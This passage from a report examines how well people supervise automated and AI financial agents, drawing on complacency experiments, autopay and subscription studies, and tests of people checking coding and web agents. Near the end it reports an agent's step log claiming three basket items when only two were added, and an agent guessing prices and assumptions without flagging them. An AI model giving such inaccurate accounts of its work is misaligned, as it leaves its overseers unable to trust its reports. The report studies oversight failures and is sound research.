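Even then, the number of missed errors rises only if the detection rate falls a long way, to below 1 − k(1 − d). The table gives some values of this threshold for a tenfold fall in errors.

| Share of errors caught before | Share caught afterwards that would let more errors through |
| --- | --- |
| 90% or less | none, the number missed can't rise |
| 92% | below 20% |
| 95% | below 50% |
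| 98% | below 80% |
| 99% | below 90% |

Careful checkers therefore have the most to lose from growing careless. Someone who used to catch 99% of errors is worse off with the better agent if their detection rate falls below 90%, which could happen without their noticing. But someone who only ever caught half of the errors will miss fewer with the better agent, even if they stop checking.

Small improvements in an agent are also riskier than large ones. If errors halve, the threshold drops from 90% to 50%. The account holder who caught 80% of 50 errors would let more errors through than before if they caught less than 60% of the remaining 25. A modest but heavily advertised upgrade might therefore do harm if the advertising reduces checking enough to outweigh the drop in errors.

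The alarm experiment fits this reasoning. The worst alarm missed 5 faults and the best missed 1, a factor of five, so the threshold was 80%. Students with the worst alarm caught 75%, so fewer faults would have got through with the best alarm even if students had ignored the gauges. Onnasch and colleagues also cite a 2007 review of 22 studies, by Wickens and Dixon, which found that the joint performance of people and automation improved roughly linearly as the automation became more reliable. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the automation than without it.

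### Recruiters, and some recent experiments

In at least one experiment, better automation led to worse results overall. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications with advice from an AI, and randomly varied the AI's quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. They spent less time and effort on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

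This is compatible with the arithmetic, because the better AI was much less than ten times as accurate as the weaker one, and professionals should catch a good share of a weak AI's mistakes. A household that follows the checking formula also puts less effort into checking a better agent, but its losses from errors still fall. The recruiters seem to have cut their effort by more than the improvement justified. But hiring differs from reviewing payments, because a recruiter judges every application and may never learn whether the judgement was right, while an account holder can often check a payment against a contract or receipt.

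Two experiments from 2025 varied how reliable an automated adviser was. Both used simple perceptual judgements and a simulated adviser, so they are only indirect evidence about modern AI.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 people online whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, which was hard to see because the split was 51 to 49. For each image, an automated assistant gave a recommendation, and the participant then learned the right answer. Over 300 images, the assistant's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Trust barely changed in either group. People who started with the perfect assistant still trusted it more than the other group did at the end, when its accuracy had fallen to chance and they had seen each of its mistakes.

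Participants' own accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's. This is weaker evidence of complacency than Holland and Neyedli suggest, because on images this difficult, following an assistant that is right 70% of the time may be the best anyone can do. The finding about trust is more worrying for account holders. If an update makes an agent worse, a customer may still trust it because the old version was good. The customer also isn't told after each payment whether it was correct.

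In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students in Taiwan judge whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. The students did this in separate sessions with an adviser that was right 82% of the time, an adviser that was right 50% of the time, and no adviser. Wrong advice slowed them down even when they answered correctly, and they were significantly slower with the 50% adviser than with none. When a second experiment mixed advisers of differing reliability at random, each adviser's overall reliability mattered less and the correctness of each piece of advice mattered more.

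Zhang and colleagues excluded four of their 36 students from the analysis because, on the harder shapes, those four were right less than half the time when the good adviser was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the students weren't engaging with the task. It could equally be a sign that the students relied too much on a good adviser, in which case the researchers removed one student in nine for the behavior that matters here.

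### When the rare error is large or repeats

In the simulator experiments, every stray needle counted the same, so they can't show whether people notice costly errors more readily. With money, fewer missed errors can still cost more in total if each one is larger. For example, three missed errors of $100 cost $300, while ten of $20 cost $200.

There are two reasons to expect the remaining errors to be larger or harder to spot. First, people give more responsibility to an agent that has done well. They might start it on the phone bill, then add the rent and later the savings account, raising its spending limit along the way. Second, companies tend to fix the common, obvious mistakes first. The remaining mistakes may be unusual ones that account holders wouldn't think to look for, so the detection rate could fall even if people check as carefully as before. However, people often notice a large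 error without looking for it, because a missing $2,000, unlike a missing $15, may cause the next payment to fail.

The arithmetic is different for repeating errors, because a person can miss the same one every month. Suppose an agent sets up 1,000 two-year series of monthly payments across many households and gets the amount wrong in 5% of them. Every household reviews its account monthly, and each review has an 80% chance of catching an error. An error then affects 1/0.8 = 1.25 payments on average, so the 50 errors produce about 63 wrong payments. The better agent makes 5 errors. If each review has a 40% chance of catching an error, each one affects 2.5 payments on average, for a total of about 13 wrong payments.

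But if people stop looking because the agent is better, each of the 5 errors runs for the full 24 months. That makes 120 wrong payments, almost twice as many as with the worse agent. At $15 each, the total loss rises from about $940 to $1,800. Households below the 90% threshold can now end up worse off too, since these caught only 80% of errors at each review with the worse agent. The two agents lead to equal losses if detection with the better one falls to about 6% per review, which in practice means that people hardly look.

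But if someone who misses a wrong amount once keeps missing it, the worse agent already produces 280 wrong payments, while the better one can produce at most 120. Real households probably fall in between. For repeating errors, then, the main danger is going from occasional checking to none. A household that reviews a very reliable agent twice a year keeps most of the protection, because even a late review stops the remaining wrong payments.

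### How well the laboratory results carry over

Participants in the simulator experiments did three jobs at once, in sessions of about half an hour, and had ten seconds to catch each failure. An account holder can check at any time, and a wrong payment stays on the statement, so people should catch more errors at home than in the laboratory. But participants in an experiment know that failures are coming, and a researcher has just told them to watch for them. Nobody does that for an account holder, who may wait years for the first error. These differences have opposite effects on detection, and there is no good way to tell which effect is stronger.

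*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it, so the low detection rates are not simply a result of testing beginners. Researchers disagree more about whether the laboratory findings hold for experts in their normal work, but that debate has centred on how much the automation does rather than how often it fails.

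In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend what they call the lumberjack effect. The more of a task automation takes over (the degree of automation, or DOA), the better people perform while it works and the worse they cope when it fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people did worse after a failure and knew less about what the system was doing. The losses were greatest where automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, which is similar to the difference between a read-only finance assistant and an agent that makes payments.

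Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that most of these studies had students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 used other participants. One of those four, a study of working air traffic controllers, found no effect of more automation on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pattern may hold for simple work but see little evidence for it in complex work.

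Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction that more automation reduces operators' awareness of the situation and worsens their performance during failures. Licensed nuclear operators carried out procedures in a full-scale power plant simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their awareness improved with more automation, and the expected drop in performance during failures didn't appear.

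Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a failure in the plant, where a valve would not close, and that the computer helping the operators never failed. More help from a working computer might well make a stuck valve easier to deal with. They added that eight crews in each condition may be too few to detect a difference, and that the experiment measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important rather than what the readings were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved when more was automated. Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis had lacked studies of professionals in realistic settings, and they regard the question as open.

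Their first criticism is persuasive and matters for financial agents. When a broadband company overcharges and a finance assistant correctly explains the bill, the assistant is like the computer in the control room, and more of its help may leave the customer better informed. But the nuclear experiment has little relevance when the agent itself pays the wrong amount and reports that all is well. The student studies are closer to that case, and an account holder is more like a student after ten minutes of practice than a licensed reactor crew.

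## What automatic payments have done to people's attention

People in the flight simulator began to miss more of the software's failures after about ten minutes. With autopay, a person can go years without looking at a bill, and economists can see some of the results in the records of utilities, card companies and investment firms. These records show what people do when they no longer have to make a payment themselves, but they are weaker evidence about how people supervise software that makes choices.

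Financial records show attention only indirectly. Researchers can measure how often people log in, how many open their bills, how many still pay by hand, and how much people cut back when a price rises, but each measure can mislead. A person can log in and read nothing. Someone who stops making extra credit card payments may have stopped looking at the balance or may have run short of money. Someone who doesn't cut back after a price rise may never have seen it or may have decided it didn't matter.

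Economists call a cost salient if people notice it when they decide what to buy or how much to use. The price of electricity is much less salient than a price on a supermarket shelf, because nobody sees it while running the dryer, and the monthly bill may be the only reminder. Gilbert and Graff Zivin (2013), in *Dynamic Salience with Intermittent Billing*, note that automated payment has helped spread occasional billing from utilities and road tolls to ordinary goods bought on credit.

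### Electricity bills

Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, tested whether people use more electricity when they no longer have to look at the bill. The hypothesis was that autopay customers who stop reading their bills underestimate the price of electricity and so use more.

The data came from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina. According to Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment*, the data cover 1994 to 2010 and include more than 14 million monthly records for homes and 3 million for businesses. Sexton measured how much electricity use changed after customers started autopay, and compared this with the change among customers who hadn't. Simply comparing the two groups' bills would prove little, because customers who choose autopay may differ from those who don't, for instance by having larger houses.

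Autopay raised electricity use by 4.0% in homes and by as much as 8.1% in businesses, according to the published paper. Duke Today reports 4% to 6% for homes. The larger figure for businesses is surprising because they have more reason than households to watch their costs. However, only 3.4% of the commercial records came from autopay customers, who may not be typical of businesses.

This comparison accounts for lasting differences between the two groups but not for changes around the time of enrolment. A family that signs up for autopay because a new baby leaves no time for paperwork would probably use more electricity anyway. Billing records also don't show who read a bill, so the loss of attention is inferred from the extra electricity use.

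Sexton found a similar effect in a program that didn't involve automatic payment. Under budget billing, low-income customers spread the cost of the expensive seasons over the whole year, and they used 6.7% more electricity. These customers may still have seen a bill every month, but the amount barely reflected how much they had just used. If that explains the increase, seeing a payment isn't enough to keep people informed when the amount has been smoothed. A savings agent that tops up a current account so that the balance always looks normal might have the same effect.

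The loss to each household is small. Using 4% more electricity adds $4.80 to a monthly bill of $120, but the household gets something for the money, such as a warmer house. It loses only the difference between what the extra electricity cost and what it was worth to the household. Reading the bill carefully every month to avoid this loss may not be worth the time. An overcharge of the same amount is worse because the household gets nothing in return.

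Sexton proposes one-click payment as a remedy. At least once a month, the customer would have to open an email, click through to a website or read a text message before the utility could process the payment. This would take a few seconds and keep the price in view. It would also bring back some of the missed payments that autopay prevents, because some customers would ignore the message. Sexton didn't test the idea, and doubts that many people find electricity prices worth their time, whether they see them on an expensive home display or on a paper bill.

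### Credit cards

Researchers can study attention more closely with credit cards, because the cardholder decides each month how much to pay. Autopay can cover the full balance, a fixed sum, or only the minimum the lender requires. In the UK the minimum is normally the month's interest and fees plus 1% of the balance, or a small fixed sum if that is larger. People who automate the minimum can still pay more manually at any time.

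*Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments* (Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) examines UK card records from 2013 and 2014. In that time, about 5% of the cards in the sample switched from manual payment to autopay, and nearly half of these were set to pay the minimum. Few switched back. The table shows what happened to the monthly bills on cards that switched to the minimum. The 20% figure comes from the business school Chicago Booth's summary of the research.

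| Payment that month | Before the switch | After the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed | 12% | 1% |
| Minimum | 19% | 52% |
| More than the minimum, less than the full balance | 40% | about 20% |
| Full balance | 29% | 25% |

Autopay nearly eliminated missed payments. But cardholders who switched to it went from paying more than the minimum in about 69% of months to doing so in only about 45%.

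People may choose the minimum because they expect to be short of money, in which case their payments would have fallen anyway. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore matched about 3,300 cards whose holders switched with cards whose holders didn't, but which had similar balances, spending, interest rates and so on over the previous six months. Repayments on both sets followed the same path until the month of the switch. Then repayments on the switched cards fell by about 40%, or £148 a month on average. (The 40% comes from an estimate of roughly −0.4 on a logarithmic scale, which strictly means a fall of about a third.) A second method, which relied on people being more likely to switch when others in their area do, gave a somewhat larger fall. Neither method can fully account for events that card records don't show, such as a warning of redundancy the week before the switch.

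Sakaguchi and colleagues simulated repayments with and without automatic minimum payments, counting late fees as well as interest. Without these payments, interest and fees would have been 19.8% lower on cards that used them at some point. That saving equals 8.4% of all the interest and fees that UK cardholders paid. The researchers think people stopped paying attention to their balances, but say they have no direct evidence of this.

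*To Pay or Autopay?* (Wang, 2024), a study of American cardholders, is more favourable to autopay. It uses data on about 63,000 accounts for a card that a financial technology company offered mainly to people with low credit scores or short credit histories. Applicants who linked a bank account to the company's app saw a few screens that offered autopay. The company twice changed its rules on who had to link an account. Autopay enrolment fell by 19 percentage points after the first change and rose by 13 after the second. Applicants didn't know about these changes, so those who applied shortly before and shortly after each one should have been much alike. This held less well for the second change, when new customers' incomes and credit limits also shifted.

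Wang found that autopay raised the chance of paying exactly the minimum by 20 to 29 percentage points, roughly doubling it. This effect lasted at least ten months. Autopay's effect on full payments faded, perhaps because people overrode the setting in months when they couldn't afford the whole balance.

Customers on autopay were late in 6% of months, against 17% for those who paid by hand. Some of that gap reflects the kind of person who chooses autopay, but the first rule change suggests that autopay itself greatly reduced late payments at first, with the effect wearing off after eight to ten months. The estimated reduction in written-off debts from autopay, 13 to 19 percentage points, can't be right as an average for all customers, because the company had been writing off only about 10% of accounts. The second rule change showed no clear effect on write-offs. It's plausible that autopay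 keeps some people from defaulting, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Wang's estimates of total repayment are too imprecise to show whether autopay increased debt, so they neither support nor contradict the main finding from the UK. Wang's data do show that many people on autopay hadn't forgotten their cards. In about a quarter of the months with autopay switched on, the customer paid an amount between the minimum and the full balance, which the automatic settings alone couldn't have produced. The app also sent an alert before it took each payment, so these customers had more reminders than many other people on autopay.

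### Inattention or lack of cash

If inattention keeps people on low payments, a higher automatic payment should reduce their debt. *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a field experiment with 40,708 UK customers who had just opened a credit card. The autopay setup page for the treatment group left out the option to pay only the minimum, but customers could still choose to pay the full balance or a fixed sum.

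In the control group, 36.9% of people set up automatic minimum payments, compared with 9.6% in the treatment group. After six months, the share of people paying exactly the minimum was 23% lower in the treatment group. From enrolment alone, the researchers would have predicted a fall in debt of about 4.5%, but they found no significant fall.

Guttman-Kenney and colleagues traced this to three customer responses. Many customers chose a fixed payment only slightly above the minimum, and the minimum caught up with it as their balances grew. Fewer people signed up for autopay, so more payments were missed. Those who did sign up made smaller payments by hand, which offset the larger automatic ones.

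The researchers' explanation is that these people had no spare cash, which reading the card statement more carefully wouldn't have changed. Among the subset of customers whose bank balances the researchers could also see, half had almost nothing left at some point in the 90 days before opening the card, and 84% had dropped to £500 or less.

This result is weak evidence on whether autopay makes people less attentive, although it seems to contradict that explanation. The experiment changed the size of the automatic payment but gave people no more reason to look at their balance. Someone who pays £30 automatically can ignore a card as easily as someone who pays £25. The result does provide strong evidence that a higher default payment doesn't reduce debt by itself.

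The people differed too. Those who switched to automatic minimum payments in the earlier UK study had paid more than the minimum in 40% of the months before, which means many of them must have been able to afford more at least some of the time. Chicago Booth also describes a survey of cardholders on automatic minimum payments, in which only 20% said they had chosen the minimum because it was all they could afford. People may be reluctant to admit money trouble, but a figure that low suggests that lack of cash isn't the whole explanation.

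Many cardholders also underestimate how long it takes to clear a debt by paying only the minimum. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues report that 96% of respondents to the same survey guessed too low when asked about a debt of about £1,030 at nearly 19% interest, which would take almost 19 years to clear. Someone who makes this mistake could check the balance every month and see nothing to worry about, just as someone who has forgotten the contract sees nothing wrong with a $60 broadband bill.

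People can pay too little even when they are looking at the bill. Sakaguchi and colleagues asked 699 people online to imagine they had received a credit card bill for £977 and to say how much they would pay. The average answer was £447 when the bill showed the minimum payment of about £24, and £535 when it didn't. Seeing the low minimum seems to have reduced the amounts people gave, although nobody had set up an automatic payment.

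Both explanations are probably right for different people. A financial agent that monitors the balance could help someone who has the money but has forgotten the debt. It could do little for someone whose bank account is empty, and automatically raising that person's payments might cause a rent payment to bounce.

### Subscriptions

People also keep paying for things they no longer want. A subscription continues until the customer cancels it, so it's hard to tell satisfied subscribers from those who have forgotten. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) partly separates the two groups by looking at what happens when a credit or debit card expires or goes missing. The customer typically has to give each subscription company the new card's details, so for a short time the subscription ends if the customer does nothing.

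The researchers followed ten popular US services through the records of a large card network. About 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement. Spending on groceries and petrol on the same accounts soon returned to normal, so most people hadn't moved to another card. Many subscribers appear to have left because they finally had to decide whether to keep the service.

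To work out how long people had been paying for services they didn't want, Einav and colleagues built a model in which subscribers think about a subscription only in some months. When they do, they cancel if it is no longer worth the price. The model fitted the data best when subscribers had an average 18% chance of thinking about a subscription in a given month, or roughly once every five or six months. The rate varied from under 5% for one service to 50% for another. Inattention raised the companies' revenue by an average of 87% over what they would have earned if customers had reconsidered every month. Subscribers to the service that gained the most stayed for 14.2 months on average, whereas fully attentive ones would have left after 3.9.

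If a household thought about its broadband bill at the average rate and recognised the overcharge the first time it did, it would make about five wrong payments before stopping them and lose about $76 of the $180 at stake. This is only an illustration, because people may monitor a broadband bill more or less closely than a streaming service, and a wrong price is harder to recognise than an unused streaming subscription.

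Even subscribers who know they want to cancel may keep putting it off because cancelling is a nuisance. Einav and colleagues built a second model on this assumption. It fitted the data almost as well as the inattention model and gave an even larger increase in revenue, about 120% on average. They can't tell from their data which model is closer to the truth, but they lean towards inattention, partly because a survey found that nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

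People who have forgotten a subscription need an agent to tell them about it, while people who dread the cancellation page would benefit more from an agent that can cancel for them. An agent could make things worse for people who forget by entering their new card details, since this would remove the one time they had to think about the subscription.

Some people know they will forget to cancel. Nguyen (2025), in *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer*, models subscribers who realise that remembering to cancel takes effort, and more effort the further away the deadline is. A longer free trial then brings a company more accidental renewals but deters some customers from signing up. As evidence, Nguyen cites an experiment by Miller and colleagues with more than two million newspaper readers. Between 24% and 36% fewer people accepted an offer that renewed automatically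 than one that ended automatically. Yet many of those who ended up with a paid subscription kept it while reading little or nothing.

People who worry most about forgetting to check an automatic service may not use one. If the same is true of financial agents, the typical user will either expect to keep checking or have given it little thought. The estimates by Einav and colleagues apply only to people who had already subscribed.

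The companies in these studies profit when customers don't look. Einav and colleagues estimate that if subscribers had to make an active choice every six months, companies would lose 45% of the extra revenue they get from inattention. They would keep the rest because customers could still pay for several months between choices. The estimate assumes that prices and the number of sign-ups would stay the same.

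### Investors and robo-advisers

Robo-advisers are closer to the newer agents, because they choose trades as well as make them. Investors log in more when they have a robo-adviser, which is the opposite of what one might expect if people neglect what software does for them.

Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, studied more than 55,000 investors who had managed their own portfolios before signing up for a service from Vanguard, a large US investment company. Customers agreed on a plan with a human adviser. Software then reviewed each portfolio every quarter and traded automatically.

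After signing up, customers logged in more often but spent less time on their investments. They saved about six hours on average, which Rossi and Utkus value at roughly $450 a year. Rossi and Utkus suggest that people were making quick visits to see how much money they had. This was good for customers in many ways, since some of the hours they gave up had gone into trading, and their portfolios became cheaper and better diversified. But customers chose to sign up, and some presumably did so to spend less time on investing, so the software may not have caused the whole change.

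The extra logins therefore don't mean that these investors checked the software more carefully. A quick look at the total won't show that the software bought the wrong fund unless the mistake noticeably changed the total. The time they saved suggests that few compared their holdings with the plan more often than before.

Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied a French robo-adviser for employee savings plans. It recommends a mix of funds, emails the investor when the portfolio drifts too far from that mix, and changes the portfolio only if the investor agrees. People who took up the service increased their visits to the website by 0.3 a month, from an average of about 1, and the increase lasted. They also traded more and stayed closer to their target mix.

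Bianchi and Brière compared these investors with people who had started to sign up and then changed their minds. This is better than a comparison with everyone else because both groups had shown an interest, but they could still differ in how much they wanted to be involved. The emails probably also account for part of the extra activity, so the increase doesn't show that keeping control alone makes people more attentive.

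Keeping control cost investors little. If the software had traded automatically, they would have earned only about 0.025% more a year, or around €9 on the average balance of roughly €35,000. Investors were less likely to follow the recommendations when markets were falling, so the cost may have been higher then. Even so, this is some evidence that a financial tool can leave decisions to people without costing them much, at least when a delay of a few days rarely matters, as in a savings plan but not with an agent that trades every hour.

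The French investors had something to do when they visited, while Vanguard's customers mostly didn't. This could explain why the Vanguard customers' visits became shorter. But the two services also served customers in different countries, and Vanguard's customers could talk to a human adviser. Nobody has randomly assigned investors to the two kinds of robo-adviser and measured how carefully each group reads its account.

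### Payments never forgotten and balances never reviewed

Whether autopay is worth having depends on what a person would do without it. If the late fee is £12 and interest is 20% a year, the average UK cardholder who switched to automatic minimum payments saves roughly £1.32 a month in fees, because they miss payments in 1% of months instead of 12%. But they also pay £148 less towards the balance, which costs about £2.50 in interest in the first month and more later as each month's shortfall adds to the debt. This estimate ignores the damage that missed payments do to a credit record, which could cost someone far more than £12 if it led to a worse rate on their next loan.

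A person who often forgets to pay, and never pays more than the minimum anyway, gains from automatic minimum payments and loses nothing. Many of the American cardholders may have been in this position. A person who never forgets and makes a large payment every few months loses the most if they stop making the large payments.

Cardholders who can afford it can avoid this trade-off by setting autopay to the full balance. This solves the problem economists have measured, since they will rarely miss a payment or owe interest. But autopay will also pay for any duplicate purchase or fraudulent charge on the card, and the bank will have no reason to contact them. These errors are no easier to catch than before, and may be slightly harder, because a cardholder who pays by hand at least sees the total.

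An AI agent could in principle do better than any of these fixed settings. It could pay the minimum on time every month and add more whenever there was money to spare, as many people did by hand before they switched. This would remove most of the cost that the UK study found. But the agent would have to judge how much money was spare, and a wrong guess could overdraw the current account. The account holder would also have less reason to look at either account, even though the agent's decisions would need checking.

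### Missed errors

These studies measure electricity use, repayments, cancellations, logins and time. None measures whether people catch errors, and none involves an AI agent. It's reasonable to infer that someone who hasn't looked at an account for a year has missed any silent error in it, but they might have missed it even if they had looked.

The closest thing to a measure of error detection comes from price increases in the subscription study. Three of the ten services raised their monthly price by $1 or $2 during the study period, which had a negligible effect on cancellations. To a customer, a small price increase resembles a small overcharge, because the company takes slightly more money than last month. But staying with a service doesn't show that a customer missed the increase. Many people would notice an extra dollar and decide the service was still worth having, but might complain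 if the charge were a mistake.

Payment records alone can't settle this, because they don't show which payments were wrong. To measure a detection rate, a researcher needs to know about the errors customers missed as well as the ones they reported. A billing mistake that affects thousands of customers would provide data on both. Suppose a broadband company discovers that it has been charging $60 instead of $45 and refunds everyone affected. Its records would show how many of those customers had complained before the company found the mistake, and how many months they had taken to do so.

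Researchers could then compare customers on autopay with those who paid each bill by hand. People who choose autopay may already be less inclined to complain, so a simple comparison could exaggerate its effect. A change like the one in the American card company's sign-up process, which moved many similar people onto autopay or off it, would help to separate the effect of autopay from differences between the people who choose it and those who don't. The same test would work for AI agents once enough customers use them to pay their bills.

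## Why people miss an agent's mistakes even when they look

If a broadband company overcharged thousands of customers, its complaint records would show how many caught the mistake, but not why the others missed it. Some would never have opened the bill, while others would have read the amount and thought it was fine.

Researchers can study why people miss an agent's mistakes by planting an error in its work and watching what people do. They don't seem to have tried this with people's own financial accounts. The closest experiments involve programmers checking code and office workers checking what an agent found on the web.

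### Programmers who checked and still missed the error

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks each. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on invented examples and question the agent, but could hand it in only after it passed automatic checks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it was plainly broken, so the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent error, so it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

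Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 65 of the cases they did something beyond the compulsory checks, so when they failed to fix the error, it was rarely because they hadn't looked. The table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the broken one | 5 |
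| Produced evidence of the error and didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

More than half of the failures came from general checking, in which participants reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. An account holder who asks an agent whether this month's bills are all right is checking in much the same way. The more successful participants usually had a particular requirement in mind. One noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and found that the code failed.

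Some participants asked the agent to write the tests. This can work, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may repeat the misunderstanding in its tests.

People noticed the error in 32 of 71 cases, or 45%. The 39% figure leaves out four cases in which they saw the error but couldn't repair it.

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained, they chose 4 or 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the silent error and 4.1 when they hadn't. If account holders are similar, their confidence is poor evidence that their accounts are in order.

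People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent error and missed the other, and ten of them said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so some may have judged their thoroughness by whether they had found something. Participants also spent longer when they fixed the error (10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 when they didn't), but part of the difference is the time it takes to fix code.

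Activity on the screen was a poor guide to careful checking. Participants who fixed the error spent 62% of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who didn't fix it. Cursor movements didn't distinguish the two groups, and eye movements and heart rate didn't do so reliably. A bank that counts taps in its app would probably learn little about how well its customers check.

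Knowledge of the work seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Similarly, someone who knows what the household's bills should be may check a financial agent better than someone who has only used agents a lot.

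### The billing task

One of the six tasks resembled household accounting. The agent had to write code that totalled each member's charges by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The version with the silent error left out refunds instead of subtracting them.

Suppose a member pays $60 and is then refunded the $60. The total should be zero, but the faulty code gives $60. Testing it with a cancelled charge doesn't reveal the error, because the code handles cancellations correctly. The test has to include a charge and a refund for the same member.

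Nine of the 12 people who received this version fixed it, the best result of the six tasks. The worst result was on a class timetable task, where only one person in 12 noticed that the code merged classes when one started just as another ended. Participants were almost as confident about the timetable (4.1 out of 5) as about the billing (4.5). Perhaps billing was easier because everyone knows that a refund should reduce the total. If so, people may catch errors that contradict common sense about money more readily than errors that depend on a detail in a contract.

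The same mistake could occur in a household budget. Someone returns an $80 coat, but the agent's monthly summary still lists $80 for clothes. To catch the error, the person has to remember the coat and look for the refund, because rereading the summary won't reveal it.

In other ways the programmers had an easier job than an account holder. They had all the requirements in one document, while a household's are scattered across contracts, emails and people's memories. They could also test the code on invented charges at no cost. And a third of their tasks contained a silent error, whereas an account holder may see hundreds of correct payments between errors and, like the people searching for rare tools, stop looking carefully. But bank statements are easier to read than code, and people might be more careful when they could lose their own money. The programmers had none at stake, and one said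 the tasks felt unimportant and not worth much effort.

### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users. One recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist, and said this "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some idea of how long such a shock lasts.

Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after a task with plainly broken code, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when they did one correct task in between. The 9% comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence that a single success makes people careless again. It is also lower than the 39% fixed by participants who did the silent-error task before the broken one. If the effect of seeing broken code had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen only to about that level. A success right after a failure may be unusually reassuring, or those six people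 may just have done badly. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of the silent errors in the last three tasks, up from 28%. They went beyond the compulsory checks about as often as before, but they were better at recognising the error when they saw evidence of it. Practice probably explains part of the improvement. Account holders rarely get such feedback.

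### Checking the agent's record of its steps

People often have to judge the result of an agent that uses websites from a record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser and lists its steps alongside screenshots.

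In one task in the opening study, participants asked the agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct saving. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

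The log can also be wrong. When one participant ordered a pizza with side dishes, the log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

In the next study, the researchers summarised the agent's work in three formats: a flow diagram, a text with links to evidence, and a list of requirements and assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the diagram, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent can follow a reasonable process and still read the price from the wrong line.

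The last study tested a new display built around the list. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

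| | Old display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers recognised, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught as many wrong answers as before. The two extra correct judgements came from wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers. People were also faster, but with so few participants, that could be chance. They were more confident when wrong, though this difference was barely statistically significant.

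Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may partly explain why people missed errors. The researchers added the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task in the browser, which would have made the two displays perform more alike than they would for someone with less time.

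A payment summary could mislead in the same way. A green tick beside "broadband paid" would be accurate even if the agent had paid $60 instead of $45.

### What supervisors don't see

Someone watching an agent shop mostly sees what the agent looks at. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using 16 imitation websites that each contained one dark pattern, a design that tricks or pressures people into a choice. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they supervised a recording of OpenAI's web agent, Operator, and could pause it or skip the rest if they disagreed with what it was doing.

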